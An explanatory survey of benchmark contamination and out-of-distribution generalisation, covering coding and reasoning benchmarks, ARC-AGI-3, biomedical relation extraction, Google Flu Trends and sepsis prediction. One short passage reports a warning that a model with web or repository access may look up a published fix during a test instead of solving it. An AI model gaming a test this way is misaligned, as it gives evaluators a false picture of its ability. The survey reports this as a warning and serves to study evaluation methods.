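More recent results also suggest that strong models do not depend heavily on remembered questions. *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that all the models compared on CharXiv, a test of reasoning about charts, scored slightly higher on remade questions than on the originals. It also reports that Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over the other models on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, however strictly Anthropic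 filtered out problems that the model might have memorised.

Researchers can check whether a question is new to a model by hiding part of it and asking the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three filled in the missing parts correctly much less often for newly generated questions than for questions from existing benchmarks.

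However, a fall in score after rewording does not prove contamination. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording can change results in both directions, so sensitivity to wording can look like memorisation. A steady score on fresh questions does not rule out shallow generalisation either. The models trained on MuSR duplicates also did better on unseen MuSR stories, so their scores would probably have stayed high on a new set written in the same style. Detecting that kind of gain requires a different test of the same skill.

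OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned a version of the programming benchmark SWE-bench that it had helped to create. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some of the tasks. OpenAI also audited the problems that models often failed, about a quarter of the set, and found that at least 59.4 percent of those problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Contamination could therefore raise scores on this benchmark while faulty tests lowered them.

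OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later reported that the best models' success rate on that benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. DeepSWE, a newer set of original tasks, showed larger gaps between models. According to VentureBeat, GPT-5.5 solved 70 percent of them, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none, compared with 39 percent on SWE-bench Pro. The new tasks are also longer, so Haiku's drop may reflect their difficulty more than contamination of the older test.

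A model can also find an answer during the test. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, warns that a model with access to the web or to a project's history may look up the published fix instead of working one out. New tasks prevent this only until someone publishes their solutions.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks to see which ones stop distinguishing between the best models. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the benchmarks had private questions. Models can also improve on a private test by becoming better at the task, which secrecy doesn't prevent.

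The open mathematical problems that language models have solved were certainly new questions. But a list of solved problems does not give a success rate, because it omits the problems the models tried and failed to solve.

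## Does a skill survive when a familiar task is changed?

A system that has learned only one style of question can still do well on new questions in that style. Some researchers therefore keep the procedure that leads to the answer but move it to a setting that is rare in text, then compare accuracy in the familiar and rare settings. A system that has learned the procedure should do almost as well in the rare setting, while one that depends on training on many similar questions should do much worse.

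### Addition in base 9

Addition in base 9 follows the same procedure as ordinary base-10 addition, except that the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 46 and 37 in base 10, one adds 6 and 7 to get thirteen, writes 3, carries 1 and ends with 83. In base 9, thirteen is one nine and four, so one writes 4, carries 1 and ends with 84.

Some sums are written the same in base 9 and base 10, such as 25 + 31 = 56. A system that ignored the change of base would therefore still correctly add about 24 percent of random pairs of two-digit base-9 numbers.

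In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on addition in unusual bases and ten other altered tasks. For example, models had to work with a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings on a board where the knights and bishops had swapped places. GPT-4, then the leading model, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 but far less accurately in base 9. Models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, so some of what they had learned carried over. But they did consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. Giving them solved examples in the new base narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

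Wu and colleagues also tested comprehension of the change with simple questions, such as which number comes next in the new base. The models usually answered correctly, so misunderstood instructions explain little of the loss of accuracy. The models tended to add better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Addition is no easier in base 8 than in base 9, so the difference probably reflects how often each base appears in the training data.

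### Accuracy that follows the probability of the answer

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) kept the task the same and varied how likely the correct answer was as a piece of text. One task was to decode a message in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whether the message is an ordinary sentence or an odd string of words, but GPT-4 got 51 percent right when the decoded word sequence was likely and 13 percent when it was unlikely.

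They explain this by how language models learn. A model that predicts text combines two sources of information:

*P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) · P(answer)*

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common the answer is in text. Suppose a model has only partly decoded a word, and the fit favours the right word over a more common one by 4 to 1. If the wrong word is ten times as common, the combined odds favour it by 10 to 4. A program that decoded exactly would find that only one word fits, so frequency would not matter.

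A year later the same researchers tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Training the model to reason at length had weakened the effect but not removed it. o1 did much better on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But its accuracy on the coded messages still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely.

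### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, into templates. A program filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each problem. Models' scores varied across versions and were usually lower than on the originals. The strongest models' scores fell only slightly, and GPT-4o scored about 95 percent on both the original and new problems.

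Adding an irrelevant detail lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65 percent, and by 17.5 percent for o1-preview. One problem asked how many kiwis a boy had picked over three days, and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. A pupil might make the same mistake, since school problems seldom include a number that isn't needed. The models had apparently learned this convention along with the arithmetic.

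### Are the altered tasks just harder?

A fall in accuracy is weak evidence of narrow learning if the altered task is harder for everyone. In 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Critics have challenged the method, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Moving a tower of *n* disks takes 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks. A model that followed the correct procedure and got each move right 99.9 percent of the time would finish a ten-disk tower without an error only about 36 percent of the time.

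People also fail at some unfamiliar problems. Margondai and colleagues report that people succeeded in only 62 percent of 13,405 attempts at ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzle test. ARC's designers often describe their puzzles as solvable by people, which means some people solved each puzzle, not that most people solve all of them.

If a model fails an altered task that is easier than the original, added difficulty can't explain the failure. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. In *Claude Fable 5*, the developer 3h4x (2026) changed the wording so that the bat simply costs $1.00, which makes the answer 10 cents. Claude Opus 4.8 still answered 5 cents in all three runs, while the newer model, Claude Fable 5, was right every time. Both models correctly answered an altered version of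 the Monty Hall problem in which the host opens a door at random. This was one person's test of a few questions, but the bat-and-ball error is hard to explain except as recall of the famous puzzle.

Larger tests of recent models have had mixed results. In the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, disguising the names lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance only slightly, but GPT-5's fell more. *HardcoreLogic* (2026), which tests reasoning models on unusual variants of familiar logic puzzles, found large drops in performance. Strong models now often keep a skill when only the names change, but they still have trouble when the rules change.

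Published variants soon become familiar too, so Epoch AI does not identify the game used in its *Mystery Game Puzzles*. The model must find the single best move in each of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Secrecy is not always necessary, however. In *Kimi K3 is Open, Opus 5 is Good*, Migdał and Grabowski had models play Baba Is You, a seven-year-old puzzle game, and found no sign in the records of play that the models knew the solutions.

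### Models trained on fully known data

Nobody can be sure how rare a task is in a commercial model's training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) removed this uncertainty by training small language models from scratch on strings of letters.

The training data used two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so that ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem called for two operations in a row, and the model learned to write out the intermediate string before the answer, as reasoning models write out their steps. The model was right every time on combinations it had been trained on, but its accuracy fell to almost zero on new combinations, even when it had seen each operation separately. It also failed on strings of a different length from those in training.

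Sometimes the model reached the right answer through the wrong steps. The two operations give OPQN in either order, so a model that had practised one order could correctly answer a problem that called for the other while writing the wrong intermediate string. A correct answer was therefore poor evidence that the model had followed the requested procedure. A little training on examples of a new combination fixed the failures. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model was expanding the range of problems familiar to it instead of learning to reason.

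It is uncertain how far this result applies to large models. A model trained on only a few combinations of two operations gains little from learning a general way to combine them, because memorising each combination works just as well. A commercial model is trained on many thousands of kinds of problem, so a general method is far more useful to it. The experiment shows that writing out steps does not by itself make a skill general, but it does not rule out that varied training can.

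### Does training on one kind of problem help with others?

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. If the models learn general habits, such as checking their work, the training should help in other subjects too.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open models given extra training in reasoning. Most of those that had improved at mathematics did not show matching gains elsewhere. The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone by different methods. Copies trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on its own attempts, also improved in other subjects, while copies trained to imitate written solutions often lost general skills.

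Games with hidden rules allow a stricter test, because researchers can keep particular rules out of the training. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) built puzzles in which a player draws a path across a grid and must discover which paths the rules allow. After each attempt, the game marks the cells that break a rule. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on 22 of these games and tested it on 17 private ones with other rules. After training, it solved 122 of the 1,700 levels in the private games, up from 67.

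Some of the improvement carried over to different kinds of task. The model gained an average of 4.1 points across four outside tests of working out rules and choosing experiments. The clearest gains were 4.8 points on decoding invented ciphers and 2.3 points on choosing experiments that rule out wrong hypotheses. The model also gained 6.1 points on a test of whether models look for evidence against their own ideas, but this could be due to chance. The researchers also separated new combinations of trained rules, which the models in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues had failed on, from rules of a new kind, and the model improved on both.

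Under the same training, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B did not improve, even on the training games. This result is a reason to be cautious about conclusions drawn from small models, although the two models differ in generation as well as size. The larger model did improve, but it still failed more than nine levels in ten.

Other games give similar results. According to the conference slides for *Lmgame Bench*, training on Sokoban and Tetris improved performance on a range of other tasks. Ning and colleagues list these as other games, stacking blocks and shopping on a simulated website.

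Transfer in programming looks much weaker when the language is obscure. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) set problems in languages invented as jokes or challenges, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight instructions. Models that solved 85 to 95 percent of standard programming problems solved 0 to 11 percent of these, and every problem they solved was in the easiest group. But skilled programmers also find Brainfuck very hard, because even a multiplication takes many tiny steps. The altered Python that Wu and colleagues used is a fairer comparison, since a programmer needs to remember only one change.

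### The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores

In the tests of base 9 and altered Python, the researchers told the model what had changed. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to Chollet's earlier puzzles, does not include that information. Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells with a few permitted actions and no stated rules or goal, so a player has to experiment. The organisation ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026.

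The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as on how many levels it completes. Ning and colleagues, who use the same measure for Witness, give the score for a completed level as

*(actions people needed / actions the model needed)²*

with a maximum of 1.15. An uncompleted level scores zero, and later levels count for more. If people needed 20 actions and a model needed 40, the level earns only 0.25. A total of 30 percent can therefore mean that a model completed well over 30 percent of the levels, but slowly.

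*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model scored 0.51 percent at the launch. Scores were low partly because models settled on wrong rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The real mechanism involved matching shapes and pushing them. The wrong theory happened to work on the first level, and the model never recovered on the second. This is the same kind of shortcut as in the complaints example, but learned within a single game.

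The table shows how scores rose. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The adapted set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
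| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz's November reviews, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, give that month's standard scores. The 97.7 percent for Fable 5.2 comes from the table in ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not list the set-up. It was probably the adapted one, because the standard score is so much lower.

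OpenAI had argued in July that the standard set-up understated its models' ability. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it wrote that it had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly when it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. Preserving the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled the score. Sol now completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as fair because they were not made for the test and any customer could use them. He still ruled out software that contains knowledge of the benchmark.

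Lost memory therefore explains only some of the early failures. In the standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent four months later, so the models had also improved.

Once a leading model had worked out a game, it also usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded. In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes in its own shorthand, recording the lengths of moving parts and the order in which to change them.

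Less powerful models can also do well with the right software around them. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against what happened and plan with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99 percent on the public games, with Fable replaying the games on which Opus scored below 80. In ARC Prize's own competition, entries had to run without internet access on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open-weight entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard using a single graphics card. As it played, its model kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs, without training on the test games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry scored 72.56 percent.

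### Two readings of the rise

Models may have become better at working out unfamiliar rules. If so, their scores should also rise on other games with hidden rules, including games no developer had in mind. Or developers may have prepared their models for this type of game once its format was public, which they could do without access to the test games. In that case, the gains should shrink as games become less like those in ARC-AGI-3.

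ARC Prize's results show that doing well on one kind of puzzle does not guarantee success on another. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few solved examples as still pictures and works out the rule. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on it and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent, but on ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6. Inkling 2 Small, a model from November, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

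Opus 5's jump to 30.2 percent in July prompted the main dispute. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) credits the model with strong logical reasoning and notes that it completed five public games no model had completed before. Guanghan Ning, who led the *Witness* paper, tested it on his private puzzles and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games.

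Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), an August survey, calls the result the year's clearest example of gains that fail to carry over. The evidence does not support so strong a claim, because the survey relies on press reports of the July test and Anthropic has not explained how it trained the model.

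Ning and colleagues published fuller results in September, but those scores are not comparable to the July figure. The table lists the September scores beside the same models' ARC-AGI-3 scores. The Decoder reports only an approximate ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Witness, first 5 levels | Witness, all 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 2.1 | 12.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 23.0 | 3.4 |
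| Claude Fable 5 | about 20 | 36.4 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 27.6 | 11.3 |

On the first five levels, which Ning and colleagues use as their main score, GPT-6 Astra scored only a fifth more than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it scored eight times as much on ARC-AGI-3. Over all 20 levels, the models rank in the same order as on ARC-AGI-3, and Astra's score is more than three times Sol's. Astra finished 10 of its 85 games, while Sol finished none. The difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 is small compared with the variation between runs, but the difference between Sol and Astra is several times larger than that variation.

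The early levels introduce the rules on small grids. The later ones use larger grids and mostly test whether a player can plan with rules it has already found. The improvement that carried over from ARC-AGI-3 to Witness therefore seems to be more in planning and carrying out solutions than in discovering rules. This doesn't exactly fit either reading of the rise. Some of the gain carried over to Witness, but much less than one would expect if models had become eight times better at unfamiliar games in general.

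Part of the remaining discrepancy comes from how the models see the board. Witness normally describes it in text, whereas ARC-AGI-3 gives the raw grid of colours. Ning and colleagues repeated their test with less help:

| Set-up | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text board and organised memory | 30.6 | 22.8 | 24.6 |
| Raw grid and organised memory | 30.3 | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| Raw grid, minimal support, as in ARC-AGI-3 | 11.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

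Opus 5 scored about a third higher than Opus 4.8 with the text board, but more than three times as high under conditions like those of ARC-AGI-3. So a large part of its apparent lead in discovering rules came from its ability to read raw grids and work with little support. Anthropic might have trained for that ability directly, or the ability might have come from better general training. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

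Models that do well on difficult reasoning tests can still fail at visual tasks that people find trivial. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) asked models to follow a tangled rope in a picture or count patches of a given shape, which requires looking back at the picture repeatedly. Three people averaged 96.1 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6 percent and Fable 5 scored 3.5 percent. Models that could write their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7 and 50.6 percent.

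Ning and colleagues also tested finding a rule separately from using it. On eight public validation games, Opus 5 scored 59.9 without help and 63.6 with general advice about testing hypotheses. When given the actual rules, it scored 97.8 and completed every level tested. Qwen3.8-27B's score rose only from 8.0 to 10.1 when it was told the rules. Opus 5 mainly had difficulty finding the rules, while the smaller model could not reliably apply an unfamiliar rule even after reading it.

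## Do systems built to find new knowledge work beyond known cases?

A knowledge-discovery system looks for facts that nobody has recorded. Telling a biologist that two proteins interact is little help if the interaction is already in a database. The missing cases are often rare, recent or described in unusual terms, so they tend to differ from the cases the system learned from. Nobody has a list of these missing facts, so researchers hide some known answers and test whether the system can find them. The result depends on how closely the hidden cases resemble the known cases left for the system to use.

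A system can find new facts in familiar material. A sentence about two newly discovered proteins may be worded like thousands of older sentences, and a system that has learned this wording can extract the fact. New facts are harder to find when the wording, the patients or the molecules are also unfamiliar.

### Protein interactions in five corpora

Tikk, Thomas and colleagues (2010), in *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Kernel Methods to Extract Protein–Protein Interactions from Literature*, tested nine methods for finding protein interactions in biomedical papers. For each pair of proteins in a sentence, a system had to decide whether the sentence reported an interaction between them. Tikk and colleagues replaced the protein names with generic labels, so a system had to learn how papers describe interactions rather than remember which proteins interact.

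All nine methods classify a new sentence by its similarity to training sentences, but they measure similarity differently. *All-paths graph kernel for protein-protein interaction extraction* (Airola, Pyysalo and colleagues, 2008) describes one of the best, the all-paths method, which turns a sentence into a network of words and grammatical links. It weights links on the shortest path between the two proteins at 0.9 and other grammatical links at 0.3, because the words that connect two names usually indicate most about their relationship. Two sentences count as similar if the same words are strongly connected in both.

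The table shows F-scores for four of the methods on AIMed, a corpus of 1,955 sentences. BioInfer is the other large corpus of the five.

| Method | Trained on AIMed | Trained on the four other corpora | Trained on BioInfer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-paths | 56.2 | 43.8 | 37.9 |
| Nearby words, no parsing | 54.5 | 42.6 | 41.5 |
| Shortest path and its neighbours | 44.6 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| Edit distance between paths | 39.0 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

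RelEx, which uses hand-written rules and learns from no corpus, scored 44.0 on AIMed. The all-paths method scored 12 points higher than RelEx when its training text included AIMed, but no higher when it didn't. On BioInfer, the all-paths method scored 60.7 when trained on BioInfer and 22.5 when trained only on AIMed, which is below the 41.7 it would have scored by calling every pair an interaction.

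The methods that performed best when trained on matching text also declined the most when the training text didn't match. The edit-distance method barely declined but was the weakest of the four on AIMed. Tikk and colleagues suggest that using more kinds of information mainly helped a method fit one corpus, though they add that larger training corpora might change this.

Later methods improved outside the training corpus too. A neural network in *Deep learning for extracting protein-protein interactions from biomedical literature* (2017) scored 49.9 on AIMed after training on BioInfer, compared with 41.5 for the best of the older methods. Two of those older methods had still scored higher when trained on AIMed itself.

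### Thresholds, definitions and leaks

Some of the loss has little to do with reading. These systems give each pair of proteins a score and accept pairs above a threshold. In AIMed, only 17 percent of the pairs interact, while in LLL, a corpus of just 77 sentences, about half do. A threshold that suits AIMed rejects most of the real interactions in LLL. Airola and colleagues measured the effect by training the all-paths method on AIMed and testing it on the other four corpora with different thresholds:

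| Test corpus | Threshold from AIMed | Threshold matched to the share of interacting pairs | Best possible threshold | Trained on the test corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | 17.7 | 70.1 | 74.5 | 76.8 |
| IEPA | 22.9 | 63.9 | 67.4 | 75.1 |
| BioInfer | 24.9 | 44.7 | 47.1 | 61.3 |
| HPRD50 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 69.0 | 63.4 |

On LLL, setting the threshold to match the share of pairs that interact recovers 52 of the 59 lost points. The system had ranked the pairs quite well but used the wrong threshold, which is a case of label shift. The same correction recovers 20 of the 36 points lost when moving from AIMed to BioInfer, so much of that loss has other causes. In the opposite direction, from BioInfer to AIMed, even the best possible threshold recovers only 3 of 12 points. Someone applying a system to new papers does not know what share of the pairs interact, but can estimate it by checking a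 sample by hand.

The corpora also differ in what they mark. In *Comparative analysis of five protein-protein interaction corpora*, Pyysalo and colleagues ran RelEx on all five. Because RelEx does not learn from any of them, differences in its score must come from the corpora. Its score differed by an average of 19 points between two corpora, more than the 13 points that separated it from a naive method that accepts every pair.

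The annotators of AIMed and BioInfer tried to mark every protein, while those of IEPA started from a list of 16 chemicals, so IEPA contains fewer irrelevant names that could mislead a system. When Pyysalo and colleagues removed all proteins without a marked interaction, the average difference between corpora fell to 11 points. They also examined 50 interactions from each corpus and found that a clear majority were direct in AIMed but very few were in IEPA. A system that has correctly learned AIMed's definition of an interaction will therefore give answers that are counted as errors on IEPA, a case of concept shift.

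Other scores were too high because test material had leaked into the training data. Suppose a sentence reports that proteins A and B both bind to C. It yields two pairs, A–C and B–C, surrounded by almost the same words. If researchers pool all the pairs and divide them at random, one can land in the training set and the other in the test set, and a system then only has to repeat the answer it saw in training. Airola and colleagues report that this can inflate scores on AIMed by up to 18 points. Two methods tested this way had published scores of 58.1 and 55.6. They scored 40.9 and 39.0 when Tikk and colleagues kept all pairs from a document in the same set, although differences in tuning may account for part of the drop.

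All these tests supplied the protein names. A working system must first find the names and match them to database entries, and it can fail there too. *HunFlair2 in a cross-corpus evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition* reports that the tool BERN2 scored 96.6 at matching chemical names in one corpus and 43.4 in an unfamiliar one. Another tool matched genes better in the unfamiliar corpus than in its own, because about 96 percent of the genes there were human, compared with 48 percent in its own. The same gene name can refer to different genes in different species, so matching is easier when nearly all the genes come from one species.

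### Language models as readers of papers

Language models are trained on far more text than these older systems, but fine-tuning them on one corpus can still make them worse on another. Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to find biographical facts, such as where a person was born or who their children are. After training on sentences from the New York Times, the model had an F-score of 87 on similar sentences but only 45 on another corpus of news and web text. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 58 on that second corpus.

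A program labeled the Times corpus by matching sentences against a database, so some sentences are labeled with a fact they do not state, such as a person's nationality. A model can score well on such a corpus by learning when the database is likely to list a fact. Human annotators labeled the second corpus, and the score of a model trained on it dropped less when tested on the Times sentences, from 82 to 62.

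Giving a model instructions and a few examples avoids some of this. *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (Mraz, Curk and Zupan, 2026) compared language models used this way with a smaller model trained on the corpus. The test set was 400 biomedical abstracts with 6,036 marked relations. The trained model had the better overall F-score, 56 to 44, but the language models led 45 to 38 on the average of the scores for each relation type, which counts rare types as much as common ones.

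The rare types matter more for discovery. One of them, the conversion of one chemical into another, had only 13 cases in the test set. The trained model found none of them, while a language model scored up to 69. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise figure, but training examples for this kind of case are always scarce.

Much of the language models' overall deficit came from one label, "association", which annotators used when no more specific label clearly applied. In one abstract, an RNA molecule "was found to bind" to another, but the annotators had marked the pair as an association. A model that answered "bind" lost a point for an answer many biologists would accept. The trained model had learned the annotators' habit from examples. Mraz and colleagues also found real mistakes, in which the language models gave a specific mechanism for a vague statement.

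Dil, Arodz and McInnes (2026), in *Biomedical retrieval-augmented generation for relation classification*, found a similar pattern across five corpora. For each test item, their system added the most similar training items to the prompt. On a corpus about gut bacteria and mental health, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's F-score, averaged over relation types, rose from 10.5 with no examples to 87.7 with 25. A conventionally trained model scored 44.0. On a corpus about drug interactions, no language model with ten examples scored above 61, while the trained model scored 84.

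Dil and colleagues attribute the reversal to the labels. The drug corpus sorts sentences by how they discuss an interaction, such as by describing its mechanism or giving advice. Knowing pharmacology is not enough to tell where an annotator drew those lines. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by changing the labels, and they trained the conventional model only once per corpus. The improvement on gut bacteria also depended on examples from the same corpus. The language model did very badly without them, so even a broadly trained model needed to see that corpus's conventions.

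### Predicting flu from searches

Systems that make predictions from records can eventually be checked against events. Google Flu Trends estimated the level of flu in the United States from Google searches. Google built it to predict the reports of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. In February 2013, the journal Nature reported that the system was predicting more than twice the CDC's proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness, as *The Parable of Google Flu* recounts.

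Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, traced the problem partly to how Google chose search terms. Google searched 50 million terms for the best matches to only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to match by chance. Others matched because they were popular in winter, and winter predicted flu in every year of the training data. The developers had to remove searches about high school basketball, and the system still missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season.

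Google had also changed its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, so people with the same illness could produce different searches from one year to the next. Lazer and colleagues proposed regularly recalibrating the system by comparing its recent estimates with the CDC's reports as they arrived. They calculated that this would have removed much of the error. In *Twitter* (2014), a reply to a comment on their article, they stressed that such problems are not inherent in work with big data.

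### Predicting sepsis in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong and colleagues tested the model independently in 2021. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a 2026 review, its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. It caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of its warnings were right. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs between 0.47 and 0.83 in various outside tests.

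One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a clue. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the clue improves the model's score but helps least in cases the doctor has not yet recognised, where a warning would be most useful.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2022, can learn from each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, using predictions the model made during care. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same visits. The table shows the variation in the new model's results. The third column gives the score, out of 100, at which a warning catches 60 percent of cases.

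| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Score needed | AUC | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 38.9% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 44.2% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 71.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 60.3% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

As with the protein corpora, a threshold from one place does not suit another. Emory's threshold would catch fewer than 60 percent of the cases in Michigan. All four health systems had trained the model on their own past patients before using it, so the study does not estimate how the model would perform at a hospital without local training, which would be the stricter test of generalization. Even with local training, results still differed among the four systems.

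Wong and colleagues think differences between patients explain part of the variation. Sepsis that patients already have when they arrive is easier to recognise than sepsis that develops during a long and complicated stay. The two lowest AUCs came from large teaching hospitals, where many patients developed sepsis during such stays.

Hospitals also differ in how they record data. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if the hospital has no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. They made up 10 percent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 percent in Michigan. The definition of sepsis also depends on records. The study counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff had both ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a hospital that orders cultures more readily will record more sepsis in the same patients.

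Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, isolated the effect of the definition on measured performance. They ran the second version of Epic's model, trained on local data, on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals and kept its scores hidden from doctors. They then graded the same predictions under three official definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The AUC varied almost as much across these definitions as it did across the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues.

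In the same data, with the definition kept as it was in training, the AUC differed little between academic hospitals (0.88) and community hospitals (0.90), but it was only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The overall AUC of 0.89 includes many people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. A hospital with fewer such patients would get a lower AUC from an equally good model.

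It is less certain how much the model adds to what doctors already know. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered one, the AUC under the training definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, and found a much smaller drop, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Neither study measured whether the warnings saved lives.

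### New drug molecules and new gene combinations

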